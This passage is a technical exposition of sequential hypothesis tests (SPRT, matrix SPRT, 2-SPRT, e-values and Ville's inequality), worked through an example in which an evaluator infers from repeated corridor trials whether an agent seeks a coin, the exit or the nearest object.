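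Stopping at a lead of two gives an error rate of 1/17, or 5.9%, which is slightly above the limit, and takes 2.94 trials on average. But the evaluator can combine the two rules by stopping if the first two moves agree and otherwise continuing until one object is three ahead. A coin-seeking agent goes to the exit on both of the first two moves with probability 0.04. The first two moves disagree with probability 0.32, and the rest of the test then errs one time in 65. The total error rate is 4.5%, within the limit, and the test takes 3.55 trials on average. Wald's constant thresholds therefore require over one trial more than necessary per test in this example.

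Few problems are simple enough to correct by hand, and Fischer and Ramdas review the alternatives. David Siegmund and others derived corrected error formulas that become exact as the errors shrink. Fischer and Ramdas recommend these formulas where they apply and are reliable, because tests using them needed even fewer observations than Fischer and Ramdas's own method in a simple case with normally distributed data. An evaluator can also set a maximum number of trials and calculate or simulate the exact error rates for different thresholds. Both approaches require knowing in advance how the test statistic will behave.

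Fischer and Ramdas's own correction works one trial at a time and keeps its error guarantee at any sample size. Before each trial, it finds the outcomes that would push the ratio past the threshold and discards the excess. It then multiplies the evidence from that trial by the largest factor that keeps the false rejection rate within its limit. The two-sided version guarantees both error rates, and in Fischer and Ramdas's simulations with normally distributed data, it needed about 2% to 5% fewer observations than Wald's thresholds.

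### A test that can only reject

The correction is easiest to follow in a simpler test, where the evaluator only wants to know whether the behavior refutes the coin goal and never accepts it. Setting beta to 0 in Wald's formulas puts the lower threshold at 0, which the ratio never reaches, and the upper one at 1/alpha. With an alpha of 0.05, the evaluator rejects the coin goal if the ratio ever reaches 20 and otherwise keeps going. Statisticians call this the *one-sided* SPRT, or the *power-one* SPRT because it is certain to reject eventually if the alternative is true. Ville's inequality guarantees that its false rejection rate stays below alpha over an unlimited number of trials.

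In the corridor, a coin-seeking agent has a 1/64 (1.6%) chance of ever making three more exit moves than coin moves. If it never does, the test doesn't end by itself, but the evaluator can stop at any point and report that the behavior has not refuted the coin goal. If the agent seeks the exit, the test rejects the coin goal after 5 trials on average.

Suppose the ratio is 16. An exit move would raise it to 64, and a coin move would lower it to 4. The limit on false rejections relies on the ratio's expected value staying the same when the null is true, and here 0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 4 = 16. Since a ratio of 20 is enough to reject the coin goal, the evaluator can count the 64 as 20 and raise the other outcome from 4 to 15 without changing the average, because 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 15 is also 16. With this correction, due to Fischer and Ramdas, a coin move lowers the ratio only from 16 to 15, and an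 exit move on the trial after that still rejects the coin goal. The corrected test has a false rejection rate of exactly 5% and reduces the average number of trials for an exit-seeking agent from 5 to about 4.6. The savings in their simulations with normal data were similar, ranging from 3.4% to 11.8%.

The one-sided test can be very slow if the agent is pursuing a goal other than the alternative. If the agent heads for the nearest object, the exit is certain to get three moves ahead eventually, but the expected number of trials before that happens is infinite, because occasional tests first drift far in the coin's direction.

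The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the nearest-object goal as the alternative. Each exit move then multiplies the ratio by 2.5 and each coin move multiplies it by 0.625, so the logarithm of the ratio, which measures the evidence against the coin, grows by an average of 0.223 per trial. Reaching a ratio of 20 takes at least ln 20 / 0.223 = 13.4 trials on average. The logarithm can overshoot the threshold, but an inequality that Gary Lorden proved in 1970, which *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains, limits the average overshoot to at most the mean squared step, with negative steps counted as zero, divided by the mean step. That puts the expected length here below 22 trials.

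### The Wald-Wolfowitz theorem

*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved Wald's conjecture that the SPRT is optimal. Any other test, sequential or fixed-length, whose two error rates are no higher than the SPRT's needs at least as many trials on average, whether the null or the alternative is true. Such a test therefore can't be quicker on average than the SPRT for exit-seeking agents, even if it is slower for coin-seeking ones.

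The SPRT's optimality result assumes that both hypotheses are simple, that the trials are independent and identically distributed, and that one of the two hypotheses is true. It also compares tests at the error rates the SPRT actually achieves. The lead-of-three test is therefore the fastest possible with errors of 1.5%, but not with errors of 5%, where the combined rule is faster, averaging 3.55 trials.

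The proof uses a different problem, in which the agent's goal is chosen at random and there is a fixed penalty for each trial and a separate penalty for a wrong verdict. Because the trials are independent, the best decision depends only on the current probability of the coin goal. If that probability is near 0 or 1, another trial isn't worth its penalty. The probabilities at which another trial is worthwhile form a single interval, so the rule with the lowest expected total penalty is an SPRT that continues until the probability leaves that interval.

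The second half of the proof shows the converse, that for any SPRT and any odds in the lottery, some loss per trial and some penalties for errors give that SPRT the lowest expected total loss of any rule. A rival test with no higher error rates has no higher expected penalties, so it can't use fewer trials on average over the lottery, or its total loss would be lower than the SPRT's. This holds for any odds, including those that almost always pick the coin and those that almost always pick the exit, so the rival can't use fewer trials on average under either goal.

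The theorem does not give the size of the saving. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) gives it for Brownian motion, a continuous random process that approximates a long series of weakly informative trials and has no overshoot. If both error rates have the same limit, the SPRT's average sample is between 36% and 75% smaller than the fixed sample, and the saving grows steadily as the limit gets stricter. It is 41% for errors of 20%, 51% for errors of 5% and 58% for errors of 1%. The corridor example fits this well. At an error rate of 1.5%, the SPRT takes 4.85 trials on average and the fixed-sample test takes 11, a saving of 56%.

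Savings near the maximum are out of reach in practice. Doerks and colleagues calculate that a 70% saving requires an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and a 74% saving requires one of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. When the error limits are unequal, the saving depends on whether the null is true. With an alpha of 0.001 and a beta of 0.05, their formulas give a saving of 73% if the null is true but 43% if it is false, because rejecting the null takes much stronger evidence than accepting it. When the limits are very small and very unequal, the smaller saving can shrink to almost nothing.

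### Agents that pursue neither goal

The 1.5% error rate of the SPRT for coin against exit holds only if the agent seeks one of the two. If the agent instead heads for the nearest object, neither hypothesis is true, but the test will still end, and it will accept each goal half the time.

The test also takes longer. Since the agent's moves favor neither object, the lead wanders, and the average time to reach a lead of k is k² trials. A fixed test always takes the same number. The following table compares them for increasingly strict tests, with the fixed test using the smallest majority vote that achieves the same error rate:

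| Lead required | Error rate | SPRT, agent seeks coin or exit | SPRT, agent seeks nearest object | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 trials | 4 trials | 5 trials |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 trials | 9 trials | 11 trials |
| 4 | 0.39% | 6.6 trials | 16 trials | 17 trials |
| 5 | 0.10% | 8.3 trials | 25 trials | 21 trials |

At moderate error rates, the SPRT is still faster on average than the fixed test. At a lead of five, it is slower than the fixed test for this agent but still much faster for the other two.

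In 1957 Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss posed the *Kiefer-Weiss problem*, which is to find the test that minimizes the worst-case expected number of trials, over all the probabilities the agent might have, while keeping the two error rates within their limits. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) gives an example with two outcomes per trial, where one outcome has probability 0.3 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under the other. With 5% error rates, the worst-case expected number of trials is 56.9 for an SPRT with Wald's thresholds, 50.8 for an SPRT whose thresholds are adjusted to the exact error rates, and 45.2 for a test computed to solve the Kiefer-Weiss problem. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) provides a program that finds such tests for two-outcome trials.

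Lorden found a much simpler test, the *2-SPRT*, that does nearly as well. It adds a third hypothesis between the original two and runs two one-sided tests at once, each comparing the third hypothesis with one of the originals. It stops as soon as either original is rejected, and accepts the other. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that, for the mean of normal data, it had over 99% of the optimal test's efficiency in every case Lorden tried. Huffman (1983) found in *An Efficient Approximate Solution to the Kiefer-Weiss Problem* that, for exponentially distributed data, a 2-SPRT's worst-case average sample size was within 2% of the smallest possible.

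The nearest-object goal is a natural third hypothesis for the corridor. With both thresholds at 20, the 2-SPRT stops after four trials only if all four moves agree. It requires a lead of three at trials 5 and 7, a lead of two at trials 8 and 10, and any lead at trial 11, so it never lasts longer than 11 trials. The test now takes 7.2 trials on average for the nearest-object agent, instead of 9. For agents that seek the coin or the exit, it takes 5.3 instead of 4.85, with an error rate of 1.8%. This small increase is worth accepting for a test that is guaranteed to end, but the 2-SPRT still can't show that the agent seeks the nearest object, which requires a test with more than two possible verdicts.

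### Capping the number of trials

A cruder way to limit the length of an ordinary SPRT is to set a maximum number of trials and, if the test reaches it, choose whichever object is ahead. Capping the lead-of-three test at seven trials raises its error rate from 1.5% to 3.6% and lowers its average length to 4.4 trials. The fixed seven-trial test has an error rate of 3.3%, so the capped SPRT is only slightly less accurate and uses over a third fewer trials on average. With a cap of eleven, the error rate is 2.0%.

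An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid false rejections can instead report "no decision" when the test reaches the cap. The false rejection rate then can't exceed that of the uncapped test, because the cap only removes chances to reject.

The average length of a sequential test is a poor basis for a budget. According to a US military handbook on reliability testing, quoted by Wojton and colleagues, planners should allow for the maximum duration rather than the expected one to avoid overruns in cost and time. Wojton and colleagues also point out that sequential tests are hard to run when scoring a trial takes longer than the gap between trials. An evaluator who runs a hundred episodes in parallel has the same difficulty, because all of them finish before the first result can stop the test.

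### Trials that depend on one another

So far the corridor trials have been independent, but an agent with memory may be influenced by earlier trials. Suppose it repeats its previous move on half of all trials and chooses afresh on the other half. A coin-seeking agent of this kind still goes to the coin 80% of the time overall, but three exits in a row are much more common, so the lead-of-three test falsely rejects the coin goal 11.9% of the time instead of 1.5%.

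The evaluator computed the ratio incorrectly, but the thresholds are still valid. The proof of Wald's inequalities compares the probabilities of whole sequences, so it does not depend on the moves being independent. *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians* (2022) adds the assumption of independent, identically distributed data only for the expected sample size. To compute the ratio correctly, the evaluator needs the probability of each move given the moves before it. After an exit move, the exit-seeking agent repeats it with probability 0.9 and the coin-seeking agent with probability 0.6, so a repeated exit multiplies the ratio by 1.5 rather than 4. Three exits at the start give a ratio of 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, which is below the threshold of 19, and it takes five to reject the coin goal. Wald's limits on the error rates hold when the ratio is computed this way.

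The SPRT is no longer guaranteed to be optimal when trials depend on one another. *A Linear Programming Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2015) derives the best test for observations governed by a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The best thresholds differ from state to state, so the likelihood ratio alone no longer determines when to stop. The difference shrinks as the permitted error rates do. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a more general 1981 result by Tze Leung Lai, which shows that for dependent data the SPRT's expected length approaches the optimum as the error rates go to zero, provided that the average log likelihood ratio per trial settles to a constant quickly enough. A test with error rates of 5% that ends after a handful of trials is far from that limit. An evaluator who can reset the agent's memory between trials avoids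 the problem.

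## Sequential tests among several candidate goals

An evaluator needs a test with at least three possible verdicts to be able to conclude that the agent heads for the nearest object. The best-known such test is the *matrix SPRT*, which Novikov (2022), in *A Numerical Approach to Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing for Bernoulli Model*, traces to a 1950 paper by Peter Armitage. It is simple enough to run by hand, but it lacks the SPRT's exact optimality.

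### Why the optimality proof stops at two goals

Wald and Wolfowitz's proof compares two hypotheses, so a single probability describes everything the evaluator knows, and the SPRT's two thresholds are the ends of an interval. With three goals, the evaluator needs two probabilities. Their possible values fill a triangle with one goal at each corner, and the evaluator continues testing while the values are in a region in the middle. The edges of that region are generally curved, so fixed thresholds on likelihood ratios can't reproduce them.

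For example, suppose the three goals were equally probable at the start. If the nearest-object goal is now 40 times as probable as either the coin or the exit, the probability that it is wrong is 4.8%. If it is 40 times as probable as the coin and a million times as probable as the exit, that probability is 2.4%. Another trial may be worthwhile in only one of these cases, but a threshold of 40 on each ratio ends the test in both.

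The SPRT also has the shortest average length under both of its hypotheses. Novikov knows of no direct generalization of this result to three or more hypotheses, and instead minimizes a weighted average of the expected lengths under different hypotheses, subject to limits on the errors. The method sets a maximum number of trials and works backward from it, comparing the expected losses from stopping and continuing at each point. The calculations are manageable for trials with two outcomes, because the number of moves to each object summarizes all the data, though many statisticians have considered such calculations too complex to be useful. In a case with three hypotheses, Novikov found the matrix SPRT very efficient compared with the computed optimum at the same error rates.

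### How the matrix SPRT works

After every trial, the evaluator computes the likelihood ratio for each pair of goals. The test accepts a goal as soon as its likelihood is at least A times that of every other goal. With two goals and equal thresholds, this is the ordinary SPRT.

Whenever the test accepts the coin goal, that goal beats the exit goal by at least A, so Wald's argument about sequences of moves gives

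P(accept coin, if the agent seeks the exit) ≤ P(accept coin, if the agent seeks the coin) / A ≤ 1/A

The same holds for every other pair of goals. If there are M goals, M − 1 of them are wrong, so the total probability of a wrong verdict is at most (M − 1)/A. With three goals and A = 40, each wrong verdict has a probability of at most 2.5%, and the total is at most 5%.

In the corridor, four coin moves in a row make the coin goal 256 times as likely as the exit goal but only 6.6 times as likely as the nearest-object goal. It takes eight in a row to make the coin goal at least 40 times as likely as the nearest-object goal. Each exit move takes two more coin moves to offset, since 0.4 × 1.6 × 1.6 is just over 1. For at least the first 57 trials, the test therefore accepts the coin goal when the number of coin moves reaches eight plus twice the number of exit moves.

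If the agent seeks the coin, the count of coin moves minus twice the count of exit moves grows by an average of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 per trial. At that rate, it would reach eight in 20 trials. The average test is slightly shorter, at 19.5 trials, because about 1% of tests end earlier with a wrong verdict.

### The closest rival sets the length

A general rule gives nearly the same answer without the counting:

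expected number of trials ≈ ln A / (smallest KL from the true goal to any rival)

The KL divergence from the coin goal is 0.832 to the exit goal and 0.193 to the nearest-object goal. With a threshold of ln 40, or 3.69, it takes about 4 trials to rule out the exit goal and about 19 to rule out the nearest-object goal. The test must rule out both before accepting the coin goal, so it takes about 19 trials.

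Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2013), in *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations*, give the rule and a matching lower bound on the expected length of any test. For independent trials, the ratio of the rule's expected length to the shortest possible approaches one as the permitted error rate goes to zero. Prabhu, Bhashyam and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Multi-hypothesis Testing in Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, explain such bounds by considering an evaluator who already knows that the goal is either the true one or its nearest alternative, and only has to decide between them. An evaluator with the full list of goals can't expect to finish sooner than this better-informed one.

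The number of candidate goals matters much less. A hundred goals with a total error limit of 5% require A = 1,980, whose logarithm is 7.6, so the test takes about twice as long as with A = 40. This assumes that the extra goals are no closer to the true one than the nearest-object goal is. Adding a single goal that predicts 75% coin moves would lengthen the test far more than adding dozens that predict 20%.

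The rule works less well when two rivals are equally close, as they are for an agent that heads for the nearest object:

| Agent's goal | Closest rival | KL | ln 40 / KL | True average length | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Nearest object | 0.193 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 1.1% |
| Exit | Nearest object | 0.193 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 1.1% |
| Nearest object | Coin and exit, tied | 0.223 | 16.5 | 27.2 | 4.2% |

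Against the coin alone, the nearest-object goal would need 18.8 trials to get 40 times ahead. With the exit also on the list, it needs 27.2, because the test has to wait for whichever rival lasts longer. A run of coin moves counts heavily against the exit goal but in favor of the coin goal. After n trials, the logarithm of the nearest-object goal's smaller lead is

0.223 × n − 0.693 × (difference between the numbers of coin and exit moves)

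The agent has no preference between the objects, but chance alone makes the difference grow roughly with the square root of n. A stricter threshold therefore lengthens the delay, although the delay becomes a smaller share of the whole test.

### Lorden's near-optimality result

If each threshold is set to 1 divided by the permitted error rate, the ratio of the matrix SPRT's expected length to the shortest possible expected length approaches 1 as the permitted error rates shrink. This guarantee is weak, because a test that always took ten more trials than necessary would also meet it, as ten trials become a negligible fraction of the total when tests grow longer.

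Lorden (1977), in *Nearly-Optimal Sequential Tests for Finitely Many Parameter Values*, proved the much stronger result that, for suitable combinations of one-sided SPRTs, the difference itself goes to zero, so the number of wasted trials becomes negligible. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, the matrix SPRT achieves this under every hypothesis at once, compared with all tests whose error rates are no higher. The result requires independent trials and log likelihood ratios with a finite mean square, and the corridor meets both conditions. It also implies that when the error limits are small, even the best possible test needs the extra trials caused by tied rivals.

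Meeting particular error limits this efficiently requires choosing the thresholds carefully. The ratio usually overshoots the threshold A, so the true error rate is below 1/A. Lorden derived correction factors for this overshoot, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that the corrected approximation works well even for moderate thresholds. In the corridor, the test wrongly identifies the coin as the nearest-object agent's goal 2.1% of the time, not far below the limit of 2.5%.

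The theorem describes what happens as errors become very rare, so it can't establish that a test with 5% errors is efficient. Lorden also computed exact efficiencies for trials with two outcomes. In some cases with small samples they were about 97%, meaning that an optimal test would have saved about one trial in 33.

In *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules*, Tartakovsky (2024) proves only the weaker guarantee about the ratio of lengths for trials that depend on one another. The proof assumes a condition similar to the one in Lai's result for two hypotheses. Tartakovsky considers the stronger result practically impossible to prove for such data.

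### Comparing a goal with all its rivals together

Baum and Veeravalli proposed a similar test in 1994. It multiplies each goal's likelihood by its prior probability, then divides the result by the sum of these products for all the rival goals, instead of comparing it with each rival separately. A threshold of 40 on this ratio means accepting a goal when its posterior probability reaches 40/41, or 97.6%.

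The two rules can disagree. After nine moves to each object, the data are 55.5 times as likely under the nearest-object goal as under either the coin goal or the exit goal, so the matrix SPRT accepts the nearest-object goal. With equal priors, the posterior odds for that goal against the two rivals combined are only 27.8 to 1, so the posterior version continues for at least two more trials. Summing the rivals' probabilities fixes the problem in the earlier example, where the matrix SPRT did not distinguish between one serious rival and two.

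However, the posterior version limits the error rate averaged over the prior, and an unequal prior can leave some goals unprotected. An evaluator who starts 98% sure of the coin goal is already above the threshold, so would accept it without running a trial. The average error rate would be only 2%, but the evaluator would be wrong every time the agent seeks the exit. The matrix SPRT limits the error for each goal separately and needs no prior. For that reason, Nitinawarat and Veeravalli chose a version without priors, given that both kinds are asymptotically optimal when the trials are independent.

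### Eliminating goals one at a time

The pairwise ratios also give a test that works by rejecting goals, an approach that goes back to Armitage and Lorden. The test permanently drops a goal as soon as any rival's ratio against it reaches A, and it stops when at most one goal is left. If the coin goal is true, each rival's ratio against it has a probability of at most 1/A of ever reaching A, so the probability of dropping the coin goal is at most (M − 1)/A.

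This version never stops later than the matrix SPRT with the same threshold, because once one goal beats all the others by A, the elimination rule has also dropped all the others. It can stop sooner because different rivals may eliminate different goals at different times. For an agent that heads for the nearest object, the coin goal often eliminates the exit goal during an early run of coin moves, and the nearest-object goal then has to beat only the coin goal. The average test length falls from 27.2 trials to 25.4.

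Elimination hardly helps when the agent is seeking the coin, and it raises the probability of rejecting a true coin goal from 1.1% to about 2.5%, still within the 5% limit. If the agent happens to make three exit moves at the start, the exit goal beats the coin goal by a factor of 64, and the test permanently eliminates the coin goal. The matrix SPRT would continue, because the exit goal has not yet beaten the nearest-object goal, and later coin moves could correct the mistake. Elimination is most attractive to an evaluator who can use partial results, since with a coin-seeking agent the test usually eliminates the exit goal within the first few trials, long before it can select the coin goal.

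In *Likelihood ratio tests for sequential k-decision problems*, Lorden also used collections of SPRTs to analyze tests whose hypotheses cover ranges of probabilities instead of single values. The expected length of these tests exceeds the shortest possible by at most a constant times ln ln(1/alpha), where alpha is the smallest error limit. As alpha shrinks, ln ln(1/alpha) grows slowly, from 1.1 at an alpha of 0.05 to 2.6 at one in a million.

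### When some mistakes are worse than others

The evaluator can set a separate threshold for accepting each goal over each rival. For example, a threshold of 1,000 for coin over exit limits the probability of mistaking an exit-seeker for a coin-seeker to one in a thousand. Each rival then has a ratio, which is the logarithm of its threshold divided by the KL divergence from the true goal to that rival. Tartakovsky gives the test's expected length as approximately the largest of these ratios.

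A stricter threshold may therefore add no trials. Suppose someone will deploy the agent if it seeks the coin, and an exit-seeker would do serious damage once deployed. The evaluator raises the threshold for coin over exit from 40 to 4,000. Reaching it takes about 10 trials, but reaching the threshold of 40 for coin over nearest object still takes about 19, so the test is no longer than before. In the corridor, whenever the evidence favors coin over nearest object by a factor of 40, it already favors coin over exit by a factor of at least 65,536. Guarding against mistaking an agent that seeks the nearest object for a coin-seeker does lengthen the test. Raising the threshold for coin over nearest object from 40 to 400 adds 12 trials, for a total of about 31.

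This second change lengthens the test for a coin-seeking agent, even though the error it protects against, a false coin verdict, happens only when the agent heads for the nearest object. The test gets longer because it must gather enough evidence to make that error rare before accepting the coin goal. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli show with a two-hypothesis example that the formula fails if one uses the probability of rejecting the true goal instead.

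An evaluator who can put numbers on the harms can derive the thresholds from them. In Lorden's Bayesian version of the problem, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe, the threshold for accepting goal i over goal j is

(loss from accepting i when j is true / cost of one trial) × (prior of j / prior of i) × overshoot correction

Doubling the harm of a mistake doubles the threshold that guards against it. The test's approximate length depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so for a coin-seeking agent this adds at most ln 2 / 0.193, or 3.6 trials.

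### When two goals remain

Some tests end without selecting a goal because the money or time has run out. Suppose the agent has made 11 coin moves and 4 exit moves after 15 trials. These moves are 16,384 times as likely under the coin goal as under the exit goal, but only 4.5 times as likely under the coin goal as under the nearest-object goal. The evaluator should report that the exit goal is rejected and that the coin and nearest-object goals both remain possible.

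If this set contains every goal that no rival currently beats by a factor of 40, the probability that it omits the true goal is at most 5%, no matter when the evaluator stops. For long lists of goals, evaluators can build such sets from e-values, which are statistics whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested.

Naming the goal with the highest likelihood offers no comparable protection against error. After 15 trials, an evaluator using this method would, 30% of the time, mislabel an agent that heads for the nearest object as a coin-seeker or an exit-seeker. A single label would look more informative than the set, but the extra detail would often be false.

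More corridor trials will eventually distinguish the coin goal from the nearest-object goal, but they can't distinguish the nearest-object goal from random movement. If both of those hypotheses are on the list and the agent chooses each object half the time, the matrix SPRT will almost certainly never end. The test does end if the agent seeks the coin, because it accepts the coin goal over both hypotheses at the same moment. The evaluator can avoid an endless test by merging the two hypotheses beforehand or by changing the trials.

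An agent's behavior may also fall between two goals on the list. An agent that goes to the coin two thirds of the time fits the coin goal and the nearest-object goal almost equally well. For this agent, the test takes about 37 trials on average and is nearly as likely to accept one goal as the other. Tartakovsky handles such cases with an *indifference zone*, a range of behavior in which the evaluator sets no limit on errors because any verdict is acceptable. This is reasonable if the evaluator would treat the agent the same way under either verdict. If the choice matters, the evaluator can cap the number of trials and report both goals if the test reaches the cap.

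## E-values and tests that stay valid whenever they stop

Most of the tests so far guarantee their error rates for an evaluator who follows a stopping rule chosen in advance. But evaluations also stop because the money runs out or the results look clear enough, and sometimes another team continues the work. Methods that use e-values keep their error guarantee in all these cases. The mathematician Jean Ville published the main idea in 1939, but the term "e-value" is recent. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, say it is about five years old and suggest that the "e" could stand for "expectation" or "evidence".

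### A bettor who doubts the coin goal

Suppose someone claims that the agent seeks the coin and accepts bets on every trial, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. Under that claim, the agent goes to the exit with probability 0.2, so a winning bet returns 5 per unit staked on the exit and 1.25 per unit staked on the coin. A bettor who doubts the claim starts with 1 unit and divides all the money between the two outcomes before every trial.

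If the bettor puts 80% of the money on the exit, an exit move multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.8 × 5 = 4, and a coin move multiplies it by 0.2 × 1.25 = 1/4. When the agent is seeking the coin, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1. Every other way of splitting the money also averages 1, so no bettor can expect a profit if the agent is seeking the coin. A large profit is therefore evidence that it is not.

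An *e-value* is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The multiplier from a single trial is an e-value, and so is the bettor's wealth after ten trials. The running wealth is a *test martingale*, which means that it starts at 1, never goes below zero, and, if the null is true, neither rises nor falls on average in the next trial, whatever has happened so far. An *e-process* is a running statistic that is an e-value at every stopping time. Every test martingale is an e-process, but some e-processes are not test martingales, which matters for composite hypotheses, such as a goal held by an agent of unknown competence.

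The multipliers 4 and 1/4 are the likelihood ratios of exit against coin. In general, putting a share q of the money on the exit gives multipliers of q/0.2 and (1 − q)/0.8, which are the likelihood ratios against the coin goal of a hypothesis that the agent goes to the exit with probability q. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, show that for any simple null, every bet at fair odds amounts to a likelihood ratio between some alternative and the null, even if the bettor had no alternative in mind.

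### Ville's inequality

*Ville's inequality* says that if the null is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha. The proof takes a few lines:

- Let the bettor stop betting and keep the money as soon as the wealth reaches 1/alpha.
- Every bet is fair and not betting changes nothing, so the bettor's expected wealth after n trials is still 1.
- Let p be the probability that the wealth has reached 1/alpha by trial n. In those cases the bettor holds at least 1/alpha, and in all others at least 0. The expected wealth is therefore at least p × 1/alpha.
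- So 1 ≥ p / alpha, which means that p is at most alpha. This holds for every n, however large, so it also holds for the probability of ever reaching 1/alpha.

The proof requires that the wealth never go negative. A casino gambler with unlimited credit who doubles the stake after every loss is almost certain to come out ahead eventually. The bettor here can't borrow, so no system like this can make a profit almost certain.

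In the corridor, if the agent goes to the exit twice, then to the coin, then to the exit twice more, the bettor's wealth runs 4, 16, 4, 16, 64, and the evaluator can reject the coin goal at an alpha of 0.05. This is the one-sided SPRT described as a bet, so it still needs a lead of three exits, which takes 5 trials on average if the agent seeks the exit. If the agent seeks the coin, the bettor's wealth either reaches 64 at some point, with probability p, or falls toward zero. Its expected value stays at 1, so 1 = 64 × p, and the test's false rejection rate is 1/64.

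Betting also gives a meaning to the wealth at every moment before the threshold, and it allows bets that no single alternative would suggest.

### Choosing the bets

Ville's inequality holds for any betting strategy, including never betting, which keeps wealth at 1 forever. The resulting test is valid but useless, because it can never reject the null. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, stress that the inequality certifies the error rate but does not determine how soon a test detects that the null is false. Fast detection requires bets that increase wealth quickly when the hypothesized goal is false.

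Maximizing expected wealth leads to ruin. Against an exit-seeking agent, betting everything on the exit multiplies the wealth by 4 on average, compared with 3.25 for the 80% bet. But the first coin move reduces the wealth to zero, and no later evidence can raise it again. An exit-seeking agent makes at least one coin move in ten trials 89% of the time. Ramdas and colleagues call risking everything in this way "betting the farm" and insist on bets that avoid it.

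The usual aim is instead to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, a criterion that John Kelly proposed for gambling in 1956. Wealth multiplies from trial to trial, so the changes in its logarithm add up, and over many trials their total gets close to the number of trials times the average change. For an exit-seeking agent, the 80% bet adds an average of 0.832 to the logarithm per trial. This is the KL divergence of the exit goal from the coin goal, and Ramdas and Wang prove that no e-process can have a higher long-run growth rate. They also show that the likelihood ratio has the highest expected logarithm at any stopping time, so the bettor doesn't need to know when the test will end.

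A bettor with the wrong alternative in mind grows more slowly. The loss per trial is the KL divergence of the agent's true behavior from the behavior the bet implies. The table gives the growth per trial for the exit bet and for a bet with half the money on the exit, which corresponds to the nearest-object goal:

| Agent's goal | Exit bet (×4 or ×1/4) | Nearest-object bet (×2.5 or ×0.625) | Ceiling |
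|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0.832 | 0.639 | 0.832 |
| Nearest object | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Coin | −0.832 | −0.193 | 0 |

Overestimating how often the agent goes to the exit delays rejection more here than underestimating it does. If the agent seeks the exit, the nearest-object bet rejects the coin goal after 5.4 trials on average, only slightly later than the exit bet. If the agent heads for the nearest object, the nearest-object bet takes about 15 trials on average, while the exit bet's expected time to rejection is infinite.

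Making the exit bet with half the money and keeping the other half in reserve gives multipliers of 1/2 + 4/2 = 2.5 and 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, the same as the nearest-object bet. Staking a fraction λ of the wealth on the exit bet gives multipliers of 1 + 3λ and 1 − 0.75λ. A cautious bettor can choose a small λ, and any bettor can change λ from trial to trial as long as they set it before seeing the outcome.

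The bettor can therefore learn λ from past trials. One rule in Ramdas and Wang stakes nothing on the first trial, then sets λ to the fraction that would have grown the wealth fastest on the trials so far. In the corridor, if the agent has gone to the exit on a share f of past trials, λ is (5f − 1)/3, kept between 0 and 1. A share of one half gives λ = 0.5, and a share of 20% or less gives λ = 0, so the bettor stakes nothing while the agent behaves like a coin-seeker. If the trials are independent and the agent's behavior doesn't change, the growth rate approaches that of the best fixed fraction, even though the bettor doesn't know the agent's goal.

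Another approach is to estimate the probability of an exit move from the moves seen so far, plus one imaginary move to each object, and bet that share of the money on the exit. Without the imaginary moves, the estimate after one exit move would be 100%, and a coin move next would bankrupt the bettor. With them, the share on the exit is 1/2 before the first trial, 2/3 after one exit move and 3/4 after two. Three exit moves in a row multiply the wealth by 2.5, 3.33 and 3.75, or 31.25 in total, so this bettor rejects the coin goal as early as one who suspected the exit goal from the start.

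The bettor can also start with half the money on the exit bet and half on the nearest-object bet, and add up the two accounts. With this *mixture*, the bettor doesn't have to guess which of the two alternatives is right. It never rejects later than the exit bet, because the exit account alone holds 32 when the exits lead by three. For an agent that heads for the nearest object, the mixture takes about 17 trials on average, slightly more than the 15 for the nearest-object bet alone.

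### Stopping without a plan and handing over the test

Suppose the evaluator's budget runs out after two trials, and the agent went to the exit in both. The p-value is 0.04 only if the evaluator had always planned to stop there, while the e-value is 16 regardless of the plan. An e-value of 16 is too low to reject the coin goal at an alpha of 0.05, which requires 20, but it is still a fair measure of the evidence. Ramdas and Wang give the example of a possibly biased coin that comes up heads in seven of eight tosses, including the last five. The p-value is 0.035 if the experimenter had planned eight tosses and 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row. Someone who receives only the data can't tell which p-value is right, but can still compute a valid e-value.

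The evaluator may decide to stop based on anything that has happened so far, including the current wealth and events outside the experiment, such as a conversation with a colleague or a news report. The decision can't depend on trials that haven't happened yet, and the evaluator has to count every trial.

An e-process allows a second team to continue after the first has stopped, which the SPRT does not. The second team takes over the wealth of 16 and keeps betting. Ramdas and Wang prove that the combined record is still an e-process, even if the second team runs trials only because 16 looked promising, and even if it designs its trials and bets after seeing the first team's results. For example, it could move the exit and choose bets to suit the new layout. If its trials multiply the wealth by 2.5, the combined e-value is 16 × 2.5 = 40, which is enough to reject the coin goal.

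Multiplying works because the second e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the first one was. P-values are much harder to combine here because the usual methods assume a fixed number of independent p-values, and the second study was run only because the first p-value was encouraging. The studies are therefore dependent even though they share no data.

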